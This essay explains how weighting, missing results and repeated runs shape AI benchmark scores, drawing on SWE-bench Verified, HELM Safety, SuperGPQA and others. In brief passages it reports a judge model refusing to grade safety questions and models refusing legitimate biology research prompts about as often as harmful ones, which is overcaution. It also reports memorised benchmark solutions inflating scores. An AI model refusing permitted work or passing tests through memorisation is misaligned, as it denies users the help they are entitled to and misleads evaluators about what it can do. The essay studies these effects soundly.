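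Leaving out failed runs often changes a score very little. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the group's own runs of a benchmark of 500 software issues, excluding 16 that don't run reliably on its systems. Leaving them out could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, but it would have changed GPT-5 Mini's result on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the tasks. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could mean anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500.

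An aggregate score can also overstate performance if it leaves out answers that the grading software failed to grade. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, used Claude as the judge. Claude refused to grade two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered, and the original report averaged the other four without mentioning the refusals. On a pass-or-fail test, a model could score 100% this way after passing only four of six questions.

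Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score through luck. If each attempt at a hard task succeeds independently 10% of the time, A's best score from three runs on the ten hard tasks would average 18%. Picking the best run separately for each level raises A's pooled average to about 75, while picking the best complete run raises it to about 73. Real gains are usually smaller because repeated attempts at a task aren't independent.

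An evaluator can also choose the aggregation rule after seeing the results. The pooled averages put A ahead and the equal-level averages put B ahead, so each developer would publish the averages that favor its own model. This amounts to picking a target mix to suit the model, and readers couldn't detect it from the score.

The same freedom exists before any averaging, in choosing the rule that test software uses to extract an answer from a model's output. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) proposes calculating an ambiguity rate from outputs the software has already collected. This rate is an upper limit on how much the score can depend on the rule, so if it is zero, the choice of rule doesn't affect the score.

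### An easy-heavy mix in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding agents for some time. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, to produce a set of 500. Each task is a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model solves the task if its change to the code passes the project's tests.

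The developers also estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 259, and over an hour for 45. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that only three tasks were estimated to take more than four hours. The human solutions change an average of five lines of code for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes and 50 for those estimated at one to four hours.

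The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a check by METR in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, although four tasks are too few to show whether the estimates are generally too low.

The benchmark also takes nearly half of its tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% from its five largest projects. If a model's solve rate were 10 percentage points higher on Django tasks than on those of every other project, its pooled average would be about 4 points higher than an average that weighted the 12 projects equally.

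Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results for 88 entries in four groups, divided by estimated time. Nearly all the entries were run with the same simple software. The last column below is the mean of the four group scores.

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) | Published score | Equal-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
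| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% | 69.0% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 88% | 76% | 50% | 0% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 43% | 33% | 78.2% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% | 96% |

GPT-5 solved 73% of the tasks estimated to take under an hour and 27% of the longer ones. Whether its published 69% is an overstatement depends on what the score is meant to estimate. In the original SWE-bench, about 22% of tasks were estimated to take over an hour, compared with 9% in the Verified set. With the original mix, GPT-5 would score about 63%. A manager might want to know what share of engineers' working time GPT-5 could cover. If typical tasks in the four groups take 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 2.5 hours and 6 hours, the answer is about 51%.

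For Claude Opus 5, the original mix would lower the score by less than a point, and weighting by time would lower it by about two points. So using a mix weighted toward easy tasks no longer matters much for the best models.

The benchmark has other problems that make its current scores hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting results on it. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that the earlier model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce task descriptions or the human fixes from memory.

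Memorised solutions can raise scores even on tasks whose flawed tests would otherwise lower them. Opus 5 failed only about 15 tasks in Vals AI's run, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have solved some of these because it knew the published fixes, since OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated, Epoch AI labels it "Flawed", and OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

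A different average cannot correct for memorised solutions, because the pass rates themselves are too high. Nor can it correct for solutions that pass the tests but don't meet the user's needs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. For a reader who wants code that is ready to use without revision, the overall scores of that period were therefore about twice as high as they should have been.

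### Several scores for one agent

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports results for Sarbloh, an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 games using an open-weight model on one graphics card. Its scores range from under 17% to 78%, depending on how they are summarized and which games are included.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Run A, share of levels completed | 78.1% |
| Run A, share of levels completed with official weights | 70.7% |
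| Run A, official score (RHAE) | 59.4% |
| Run B, official score | 63.5% |
| Best run for each public game | 72.5% |
| Hidden games, official score | 16.53% |

Run A completed 143 of the 183 public levels. According to the paper, it lost 40.6 points under the official rule: 20.1 for levels the agent never reached, 9.2 for levels it reached but didn't complete, and 11.3 for taking more actions than people. If the run had completed the same levels at human efficiency, it would have scored 70.7%. The public scores are labeled unweighted in one of the paper's captions, but this breakdown uses the official level weights and gives the same score, 59.4%.

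The drop from 78.1% to 70.7% comes entirely from the official aggregation rule, which gives later levels more weight and counts all games equally. The further drop to 59.4% comes from measuring efficiency as well as completion. Which run looks better also depends on the measure. Run B completed 138 levels, five fewer than run A, but scored 4.1 points higher because it used fewer actions on the levels it completed.

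The 72.5% combines the best score on each game from different runs, including separate reruns of difficult games, so Sarbloh never achieved it in one pass. Selecting scores this way greatly affects comparisons with other systems. The paper's strongest commercial baseline, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 54.8%. Sarbloh leads it by 17.7 points with the best run per game, but by only 4.6 with run A and 8.7 with run B.

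Aggregation cannot explain the low score on the hidden games, because the official formula is the same. Run B is the closest comparison because, like the hidden-set run, it used Sarbloh's image-analysis software, which was off in run A. Run B scored 47 points higher than the hidden-set run. The games are different, the developer could study the public ones while building the agent, the software changed between runs, and the nine-hour limit covers the whole hidden set. The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Sarbloh's score on new games under competition conditions is 16.53%, and the 72.5% figure overstates it by 56 points.

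### Uneven performance within a benchmark

Even in a new benchmark, a model's overall score can be far above its score on the hardest tasks. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, grouped into seven tiers of difficulty. The strongest model originally tested won 71.4% of games overall but only 40% of those in the two hardest tiers. GPT-6 Astra later won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness, but two-thirds of those in the two hardest tiers.

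Builders can report such differences when they have already sorted the tasks into levels. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) presents a way to find them when nobody has labelled the groups. The method divides a benchmark into clusters of questions to which a model responds similarly. A measure called HARMONY then rates how evenly the model performs across the clusters, on a scale from 0 to 1.

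The calculation gives each cluster a mass that depends on its size and on how close its pass rate is to the overall average:

mₖ ∝ sₖ × exp(−((pₖ − μ)/b)²)

HARMONY = −Σ mₖ log mₖ / log K

sₖ is the cluster's share of the questions, pₖ is its pass rate, μ is the pooled average and K is the number of clusters. The masses add to one. The bandwidth b sets how far a pass rate can be from the average before the cluster loses most of its mass, and b grows with the typical spread of the model's pass rates. A low value means a few clusters hold most of the mass, so the average may represent only part of the benchmark.

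Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. They then removed questions that were very similar to others and recalculated accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge, often by a statistically significant amount.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with low HARMONY are more likely to overstate broad competence. The removal experiment is good evidence that scores on these benchmarks depend on the mix of questions, but weaker evidence that the scores are too high, since removing questions can raise or lower an average. The comparison also somewhat favours benchmarks with high HARMONY, because the experiment removed as little as 5% of the questions where HARMONY was high and up to half where it was low. However,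 they also checked how sensitive the results were to the removal rate.

HARMONY is also easy to misread as a measure of how much pass rates differ. Treating the three levels of the invented benchmark as clusters gives 0.72 for model A and 0.53 for model B, even though B's pass rates are much closer together. B's bandwidth is only a quarter of A's, so a level the same distance from the average loses more of its mass for B than for A. A model with identical pass rates on all three levels would get 0.82 instead of 1, because the levels differ in size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as a complement to results for each part of a benchmark, and for A and B the three pass rates are clearer.

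Their results show that evenness can change during training with only slight changes in average accuracy. As two OLMo 2 models were trained on more data, HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily. Larger models were more even in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even in the Qwen and Llama families, so size alone doesn't predict how well an average represents a model's performance.

### Safety scores and the worst category

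Uneven results matter more in safety tests, where strong performance in one category doesn't make up for failure in another. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in nine categories and 10% in the tenth, its equal-level average is about 90%, even though it usually helps with the tenth kind of harm.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, which combines five datasets into one score. Four of the datasets test whether models handle harmful requests safely. Averaged across the models in the suite, pass rates are between 92% and 94% on three of these datasets and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench. A simple mean of the four would be roughly 86%.

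The saturated datasets also hide differences between models. On HarmBench, closed models averaged 77.6% and open-weight models 50.7%. If the two groups did equally well on the other three datasets, this 27-point gap would shrink to less than 7 points in the mean of all four datasets. Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if two judge models both gave it full marks, so the pass rates are strict.

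HarmBench itself combines different behaviours. Of the 398 items in the analysis, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place a harmful request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. A model that refused every harmful request but reproduced all the copyrighted text would score 75%. A model that reproduced no copyrighted text but complied with a third of the harmful requests would get the same score, though most people would consider it far more dangerous.

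Real models differ in this way too, though less starkly. Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models that explain the results by a single refusal ability with others that use a separate ability for each of the three types. They fitted each on 80% of the results and predicted the rest. The version with three abilities had a prediction error of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single-ability version. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but they correlated with the copyright ability at only 0.45 and 0.60. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends partly on whether it memorised that text, which has little to do with recognising danger.

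The single score can also create apparent differences between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability performed differently on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched the models on ability for each type of request, performance differed on only one item. They caution that real differences may remain, because they estimated each ability from the same items they were testing, which can hide such differences.

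*SafeLawBench* (2025) reports safety rates by risk category for a range of older models. The average rate was 68.8%, but rates for individual categories ranged from 26.3% to 87.3%, so the lowest was 42.5 points below the average. Part of this gap probably reflects differences between models, because two versions of Vicuna, an early open model, scored lowest in every category.

A high refusal rate can be misleading even if it is the same in every category of harm, because a model may refuse legitimate requests just as often. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts and uses Youden's J to measure how well they distinguish between levels of risk. Here, J is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of each has a J of zero. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the tested models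 but a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refused about half as often.

The lowest category score is the natural summary if the concern is an attacker who can choose the type of request. It equals the weighted average with all the weight on the weakest category. However, the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. Suppose a model's true refusal rate for harmful requests is 95% in each of ten categories, and a test has 20 requests per category. By chance alone, the model's lowest category score would average about 87%. A low score in a small category is therefore a reason to test that category further before concluding that the model has a specific weakness.

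### When a score understates ability

The choice of weights can also make a score too low. The support desk's requests are mostly easy, so model A's equal-level average of 50 is 30 points below its actual performance there.

Equal weights can also give a few tasks far too much influence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 78.2% in Vals AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, but their equal-level averages are 54% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Opus. The group of tasks over four hours has only three tasks, so each counts for 8.3 points of that average, compared with 0.2 points of the published score. Opus solved one of the three and GPT-5.4 solved none, although GPT-5.4 solved 21 of the 45 tasks over an hour and Opus solved 19. Merging the two longest groups raises the averages to about 70% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Opus, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead.

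Impossible tasks also pull scores down. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because it believed that the original benchmark underestimated AI agents. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the Verified set, but the new set also had a larger share of easy tasks. OpenAI therefore compared pass rates within each difficulty group, which a change in the mix alone would not have affected. Those rates apparently stayed the same on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original. On the Verified set they rose, which suggests that removing unfair tasks accounted for at least part of the improvement. The evidence was clearest for the two easiest groups, which had the most tasks.

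An underestimate can be the more serious error when a test is meant to detect dangerous abilities. OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track how well its models could act autonomously, and warned that better software around a model could greatly increase its performance. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early system to 28.3% with a later one. The best result from several systems or attempts can be a better estimate of what a determined user could achieve with a model than the result of a single ordinary run.

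## Reporting weighted and unweighted figures together

An evaluator can't know every reader's target mix, but can publish enough for readers to compute the average they need. This takes only a few items:

- the number of tasks in each level
- the pass rate on each level, preferably with the number of solved tasks
- the weights behind every composite score
- the number of missing results and how the evaluator scored them
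- the number of runs per task and how the evaluator combined them

The table below gives this information for models A and B. Each model attempted every task once, and no results are missing. The figures after ± are standard errors. Those for A's lead are calculated as if the two models' results were independent.

| Result | Tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy level | 60 | 54 solved (90%) | 48 solved (80%) | +10 |
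| Medium level | 30 | 15 solved (50%) | 15 solved (50%) | 0 |
| Hard level | 10 | 1 solved (10%) | 4 solved (40%) | −30 |
| Pooled average (weights 60%, 30%, 10%) | 100 | 70 ± 3.7 | 67 ± 4.4 | +3 ± 5.8 |
| Equal-level average (weights of one third) | 100 | 50 ± 4.6 | 56.7 ± 6.2 | −6.7 ± 7.7 |

The averages in the last two rows can't replace the results for each level in the first three. A model that solved 50 easy tasks, 20 medium ones and no hard ones would have the same pooled average as A, 70, and the same equal-level average, 50. So would a model that solved 58, 10 and 2. But with the support desk's mix of 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard requests, these two models would score 77 and 83, while A scores 80. The desk needs the results for each level to tell the three models apart.

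### Missing results and repeated runs

Evaluators treat missing results in different ways. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves a task out of the score if it can't read the grading model's verdict, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. But scorers that extract answers by pattern count the tested model's answer as wrong if it lacks the required format. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. This substantially lowered some hosts' scores, although the errors came from the hosts' systems and not from the models.

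Publishing the number of missing results for each level lets readers calculate how much those results could change the average. Suppose the grader failed to grade two of the ten hard tasks and A solved one of the other eight. Leaving out the two ungraded tasks gives A a pass rate of 12.5% on the hard level and an equal-level average of 50.8. If they were graded, the average could be anywhere from 50, if A failed both, to 56.7, if A solved both and tied with B.

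Readers also can't interpret the number of runs unless the evaluator explains how the runs were combined. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually run benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the results. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes averaging as the default in Inspect, but the software can also keep the best attempt or estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The same five runs could therefore produce an average or a much higher score.

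### SuperGPQA's four averages

Some benchmarks publish several averages. MMTEB gives two means and a rank, GENEB checks its ranking under two averages, and Witness has one score for the first five levels and another for all 20. *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) publishes four averages for each model. Its 26,529 graduate-level multiple-choice questions are divided into 285 subfields, which are grouped into 72 fields and 13 disciplines. One average gives equal weight to each question, and the other three give equal weight to each subfield, field or discipline.

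| Model | Questions count equally | Subfields count equally | Fields count equally | Disciplines count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.82 | 62.61 | 61.23 | 59.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 60.24 | 61.62 | 60.95 | 60.99 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 55.22 | 54.94 | 52.11 | 48.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.16 | 51.38 | 51.23 | 53.15 |

DeepSeek-R1's four averages are within 2.7 points of each other, while o3-mini's span 6.9. o3-mini leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7.1 points when questions count equally but trails it by 4.8 when disciplines count equally. It is about 17 points ahead of Claude in science and about 17 behind in history. Science has 37% of the questions and history under 3%, but each has a thirteenth of the weight when disciplines count equally.

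DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero also swap order between the two averages. R1 beats R1-Zero only in science and engineering, by about 4 and 3 points. These two disciplines have 67% of the questions but only 15% of the weight in the discipline average.

The second reversal is less certain than the first. If the questions are independent, R1's 1.6-point lead in the question average is more than three times its standard error of about 0.4. R1-Zero's 1.0-point lead in the discipline average has a standard error of about 0.9, because disciplines with few questions, such as sociology with 143, count as much in that average as science with 9,838. Claude's 4.8-point lead over o3-mini is more than five times its standard error. These models are from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current ones, but the effect of the weights doesn't depend on their age.

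Du and colleagues explain that they collected a similar number of reference books for each subfield, but more science and engineering questions passed their checks for quality and difficulty. The large share of science questions therefore reflects the selection process rather than anyone's workload, which is a reason to look beyond the question average. Du and colleagues consider this mix suitable for testing complex reasoning, and they report only DeepSeek-R1's question average, 61.82, in the abstract.

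The paper also reports the number of questions and every model's score for each discipline, so a reader can check the averages. R1-Zero's 13 discipline scores average 60.24 when weighted by the number of questions and 60.99 when weighted equally, both matching the published averages. A user who cares only about law and medicine can compute an average for those two disciplines from the same table.

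### InfoOrgBench's stated weights

An evaluator can state the weights exactly in two sentences. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents sort scattered records, such as meeting notes, into nested folders. It weights tasks equally within each of three families, and weights the families equally in the overall average. Each family has 50 tasks, so each task has 1/150 of the weight, and a pooled average over all tasks would equal the overall average.

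The score for a single task also depends on weights. The scoring software takes three records at a time and checks whether the agent has grouped the right two most closely. Some of these trios test the upper tier of folders, such as which meeting a note belongs to, and others test the lower tier, such as which section of the meeting's summary it belongs to. There are more upper-tier trios, so they would dominate a pooled score. The main measure, the Structure Score, therefore gives both tiers equal weight and deducts points for unnecessary folders. Ou and colleagues publish the pooled version alongside it.

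The two versions can rank systems differently. GPT-6 Luna, run with OpenAI's Codex software, scores 65.3 on the pooled measure, and Claude Haiku 5.5, run with DeepSeek's software, scores 63.1. On the Structure Score, Claude Haiku 5.5 leads 65.9 to 63.0. Part of this reversal comes from the deduction for unnecessary folders, which lowers GPT-6 Luna's score more, so equal weights for the two tiers explain only some of it.

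Ou and colleagues also state that they multiply each task's grouping score by the share kept after the folder deduction before averaging across tasks. Averaging first would give a different number. If an agent had grouping scores of 1 and 0.5 on two tasks and kept 100% and 80% of them after the deduction, the average of the products would be 0.70, while the product of the averages would be 0.675. An output that loses or alters a record scores zero and stays in the average.

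Each system attempted each task once. Ou and colleagues ran one system three times to estimate the effect of chance. Its overall scores differed by at most 0.4 points, although its score on an individual task changed by an average of 5.9 points between two runs. They conclude that differences of about one point between systems may be due to chance. They also disclose that all 50 tasks built from software issue threads use the same three parent issues, so those tasks provide less independent evidence than 50 unrelated tasks would.

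### Defaults in evaluation software

Many evaluators never explicitly choose an average because their software has a default. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, a setting called `weight_by_size` determines how sets of tasks are weighted when they are combined into a group, as the program's *Groups & Benchmarks* explains. The default, `true`, gives the pooled average, and `false` gives every set equal weight. Changing the setting to `false` would put B ahead of A. The program's *Group Configuration* explains that a group has no overall score unless its configuration specifies one.

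The default was `false` in at least one earlier version of the program. The same configuration file could therefore produce an equal-weight average with one version and a pooled average with another. A report that names the software should also give its version or state the weights.

Inspect pools by default too. Its `grouped()` function calculates a score for each category and an overall score called "all". By default, it calculates "all" from the individual tasks, but with the setting `all="groups"` it takes the mean of the category scores. An evaluator who changes this setting needs to check the standard error as well. UK AISI's example pairs the category scores with the ordinary standard error over all tasks, which describes the pooled average. For B, that standard error would be 4.7 points, while the standard error of the equal-level average is 6.2 points.

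By contrast, according to its documentation, Braintrust, a company that sells tools for testing AI applications, displays grouped experiments using a simple mean of their averages, regardless of how many examples each experiment has. The documentation also describes a database query that users can run to get an average weighted by the number of examples.

If two reports use different default averages without stating them, their scores can't be compared. If one laboratory publishes A's pooled average of 70 and another publishes B's equal-level average of 56.7, A appears to lead by 13.3 points. No single set of weights applied to both could produce a lead that large, because A's biggest lead on any level is 10 points. If the laboratories swapped methods, B would appear to lead by 17 points.

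MMLU scores have this problem. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* explains that its main MMLU figures for the Llama 3.1 models give the 57 subjects equal weight, whereas lm-evaluation-harness pools the questions. Meta also publishes pooled averages, which for the instruction-tuned models, tested with five worked examples in the prompt, are 69.44 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 84.0 for the 70-billion and 87.71 for the 405-billion.

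Reporting both averages lets readers check whether the averaging method explains a discrepancy. vLLM's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a results page from a project that makes software for running language models, gives an lm-evaluation-harness score of 68.67 for the smallest model. Meta's pooled figure is 0.8 points higher. Since both are pooled averages, the gap must have another cause, such as the prompt or the way the software reads the answers. The standard error of 0.37 on vLLM's page doesn't explain the gap either, because it mainly describes how the score would vary with different questions, and both tests used the same MMLU questions.

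On MMLU, the choice of average usually matters less than these other settings. In Hait's comparison, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score changed by only 0.14 points when each question counted equally instead of each subject. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported scores that differed from developers' published ones by up to 5 points. Claude 2.1, for example, scored 73.5 instead of the published 78.5. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced an earlier disagreement over a Llama model's MMLU score to different implementations of the test.

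Differences in how a test is run can affect agents' scores even more. According to Epoch AI, changing the software around the model moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Stating the weights removes one source of confusion, which is minor on MMLU but major on SuperGPQA. It doesn't make two scores comparable if the tests were run differently.

### What official and shared standards ask for

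In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and accepted comments on it until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, so it can't require anyone to publish weights or results by level.

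In a separate report on the statistics, AI 800-3, NIST argues that common ways of reporting results rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different meanings of performance, such as accuracy on the questions in a test and expected accuracy on similar questions. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and used statistical models to estimate expected accuracy on similar questions and the difficulty of each question.

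Evaluators should state whether a standard error assumes a fixed mix of levels, as those in the table for A and B do, because this affects how readers should interpret it.

International guidance does not settle this either. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that measure AI systems, published a document on best practice for automated evaluations, but the document excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

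Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results, takes a more practical approach. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the project, which researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead. Each record has four blocks of information:

- who produced the result and how
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
- the settings they used to generate answers
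- the scores and how to interpret them

Contributors can also add the model's output for each question. With these outputs and a label for each question's level, a reader could compute any average. But the outputs are optional and contributors may leave fields blank, so a reader may not be able to recompute a score with other weights. The organisers accept incomplete records to avoid losing useful data, and they can mark missing information explicitly. Tools that automatically convert results from lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect make it easier to contribute complete records.

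The leniency is understandable because developers disclose so little. The project's database has about 230,000 results. Model providers named the platform that ran their model only 2% of the time, and disclosed important generation settings, such as the randomness of a model's answers, less than 25% of the time.

These figures are the closest available evidence on how often papers disclose their weights, but they come from other settings. The GAIA and *TaxoBench* tables show that a published average can leave readers to work out how it was calculated, but two examples don't show how common this is. A survey could sample benchmark papers and count how many report both the weights and the results for each level.

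### MLPerf's decision to publish no summary score

An evaluator can also avoid choosing weights by publishing only the separate results. MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite that measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, does this. Its training results show how long a system takes to train each of several models to a set standard.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for not combining these times. First, a summary score needs weights, and no weights would represent all the suite's users and applications. Second, companies may submit results for only some of the benchmarks, perhaps because they designed a chip for particular applications. Summary scores would then compare systems on different tests.

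The first reason applies equally to AI models. The second is weaker, because an evaluator can usually run every task on every model. A reader comparing dozens of models on 57 MMLU subjects will want a summary, and if the builder publishes only separate results, someone else may publish an index with weights that suit a different purpose. The separate pass rates for A and B are easy enough to read without a summary, because there are only three levels.

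### Choosing the primary figure in advance

Publishing several averages lets developers easily quote whichever one favours their model, even when it is no better than the model it is compared with. Suppose A and B were equally good on every level, with random errors as large as those in the table. The weighted and unweighted averages would each put A ahead half the time, but at least one of them would do so about 60% of the time. More averages would raise this figure.

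Making all the averages public at least lets readers see which ones a developer left out. If all but one were hidden, the developer could still calculate the others privately and publish the best. A better safeguard is for the evaluator to name one primary figure and its target mix before seeing the results, and to present the other averages as checks. Ou and colleagues follow part of this advice by naming the Structure Score as their primary measure and also reporting the pooled score.

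For the support desk, the primary figure would be the average weighted by its mix of requests. A scores 80 ± 3.4 and B scores 73.5 ± 4.4, so A leads by 6.5 ± 5.6 points. The 95% interval for that lead runs from −4.5 to +17.5, so A is the better choice on present evidence, but the matter is not settled. The pooled average also favours A, while the equal-level average favours B, which shows that the choice depends on the desk's workload. If hard requests replaced easy ones and rose from 5% to more than about 21% of the total, B would take the lead.

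The evaluation software Inspect lets a test's author declare a `headline_metric`, which it saves in the log of each run with the resulting score. If the author doesn't declare one, Inspect uses the first measure of the first score, so the headline figure depends on the order of a list. The declaration alone doesn't prove that the author chose the measure before seeing results. To prove that, the author has to publish the test's definition, with a date, before running the models.

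A benchmark builder who has seen trial results can choose weights that suit a particular model. The weights therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on any model's score, such as a log of real requests. If builders later change the weights, for example because the workload has changed or they have found faulty tasks, they should publish scores under both the old and new weights for at least one version, so that readers can separate the models' progress from the effect of the change.
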